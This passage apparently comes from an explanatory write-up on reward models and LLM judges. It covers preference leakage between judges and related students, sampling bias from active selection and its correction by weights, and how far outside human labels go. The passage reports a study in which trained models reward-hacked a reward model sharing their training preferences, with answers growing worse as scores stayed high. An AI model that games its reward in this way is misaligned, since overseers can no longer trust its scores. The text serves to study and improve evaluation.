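| Writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The size of the effect depends on the models. It almost disappeared when Li and colleagues compared students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The effect also grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data, and they found no minimum share needed for it to appear.

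The score also depended on the training method. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the two models' preferences between responses, using DPO, instead of imitating the models' text. This suggests that a judge passes on less of its bias by labelling other models' responses than by writing examples for the learner to copy. ActiveUltraFeedback's judge did both, since it was also one of the 30 models that wrote responses.

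Judges did no better than guessing when asked whether they recognised a related student, so asking them would not be a useful check. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified the student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the leakage for one pair of models. In a separate test against human verdicts, changing the judge's instructions and paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the bias, but adjusting the judge's scores using held-out examples reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

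### Active selection and the training sample

Even with perfect labels, the estimated error rate can be misleading if the labelled examples are unrepresentative. Suppose 1% of 10,000 trips include a close pass. A reward model scores 40% of those trips and 2% of the rest incorrectly, so its overall error rate is about 2.4%. If an acquisition function selects 200 trips and half of them include a close pass, the error rate on the labelled trips will be about 21%.

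Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct for this by giving each labelled example a weight. If the pool has N examples, the developers will label M of them, and the mth example had a probability q of being the next pick, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

With random selection, every weight is 1. When 200 trips are picked from 10,000, the first pick gets a weight of 0.12 if it was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, and 1.98 if it was half as likely. The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole pool.

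The correction requires every trip to have some chance of selection, but a rule that always takes the highest score gives most trips none. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, or turning the scores into selection probabilities.

In their tests, the weights clearly improved linear regression. A straight line cannot fit every part of a curved pattern, so oversampling the unusual parts pulls the whole line towards them. A linear reward with a single weight for grass has the same problem. If the acquisition function picks mostly rainy days, that weight will penalize grass too heavily on dry ones.

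However, using the weights to train neural networks that classified images made no difference or did slight harm. Farquhar and colleagues explain that overfitting makes a network's error look too low on its training data, while choosing hard examples makes it look too high, so the two biases partly cancelled out. They still recommend the weights for measuring a finished model's error, where overfitting to the training data is no longer an issue.

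Query synthesis fits this framework poorly. A search that constructs trajectories from scratch has no fixed pool, and developers rarely know how often a constructed trajectory would occur in use. Weighting by frequency would also work against the purpose of many safety queries, because it gives little weight to bad behaviour that is rare in the data but that an agent may seek out. Weights therefore help estimate how well the reward model does on typical behaviour, but they are a poor guide to whether it is safe to optimise.

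### How far outside labels go

Labelling some examples at random helps detect shared errors, because random selection doesn't depend on the models' predictions. If all five reward models are wrong for the same reason on 15% of trips, 20 random human labels have a 96% chance of including at least one of those trips. But an error that affects 1 trip in 1,000 takes about 3,000 random labels to find with 95% probability. A small random sample can therefore catch common shared errors, while rare ones require a targeted search, and neither method helps with behaviour that the generator cannot produce.

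Developers can also use a few human labels to correct an average calculated from many model labels. Suppose a model judge approves 90% of 10,000 trips. On a random 200 of them, it also approves 90%, but people approve only 82%. Subtracting the 8-point difference gives an estimate of 82% for the whole set. This corrects the average, but it doesn't show which of the other 9,800 verdicts are wrong.

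Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the required number of true labels by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it. A more capable judge may reduce the number further.

Evaluation labels also need to come from a source independent of the learner's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues first graded their trained models with a large reward model that had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble. When they used a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, they found more reward hacking. In some cases, the language model's ratings showed that answers got worse with further training, a decline that the reward model's scores had not shown.

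People also share errors, though less than the language models in Kohli's study. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Adding labellers does not help if they all see the same misleading evidence, so a hundred people may all approve the clip in which the pedestrian vanishes.
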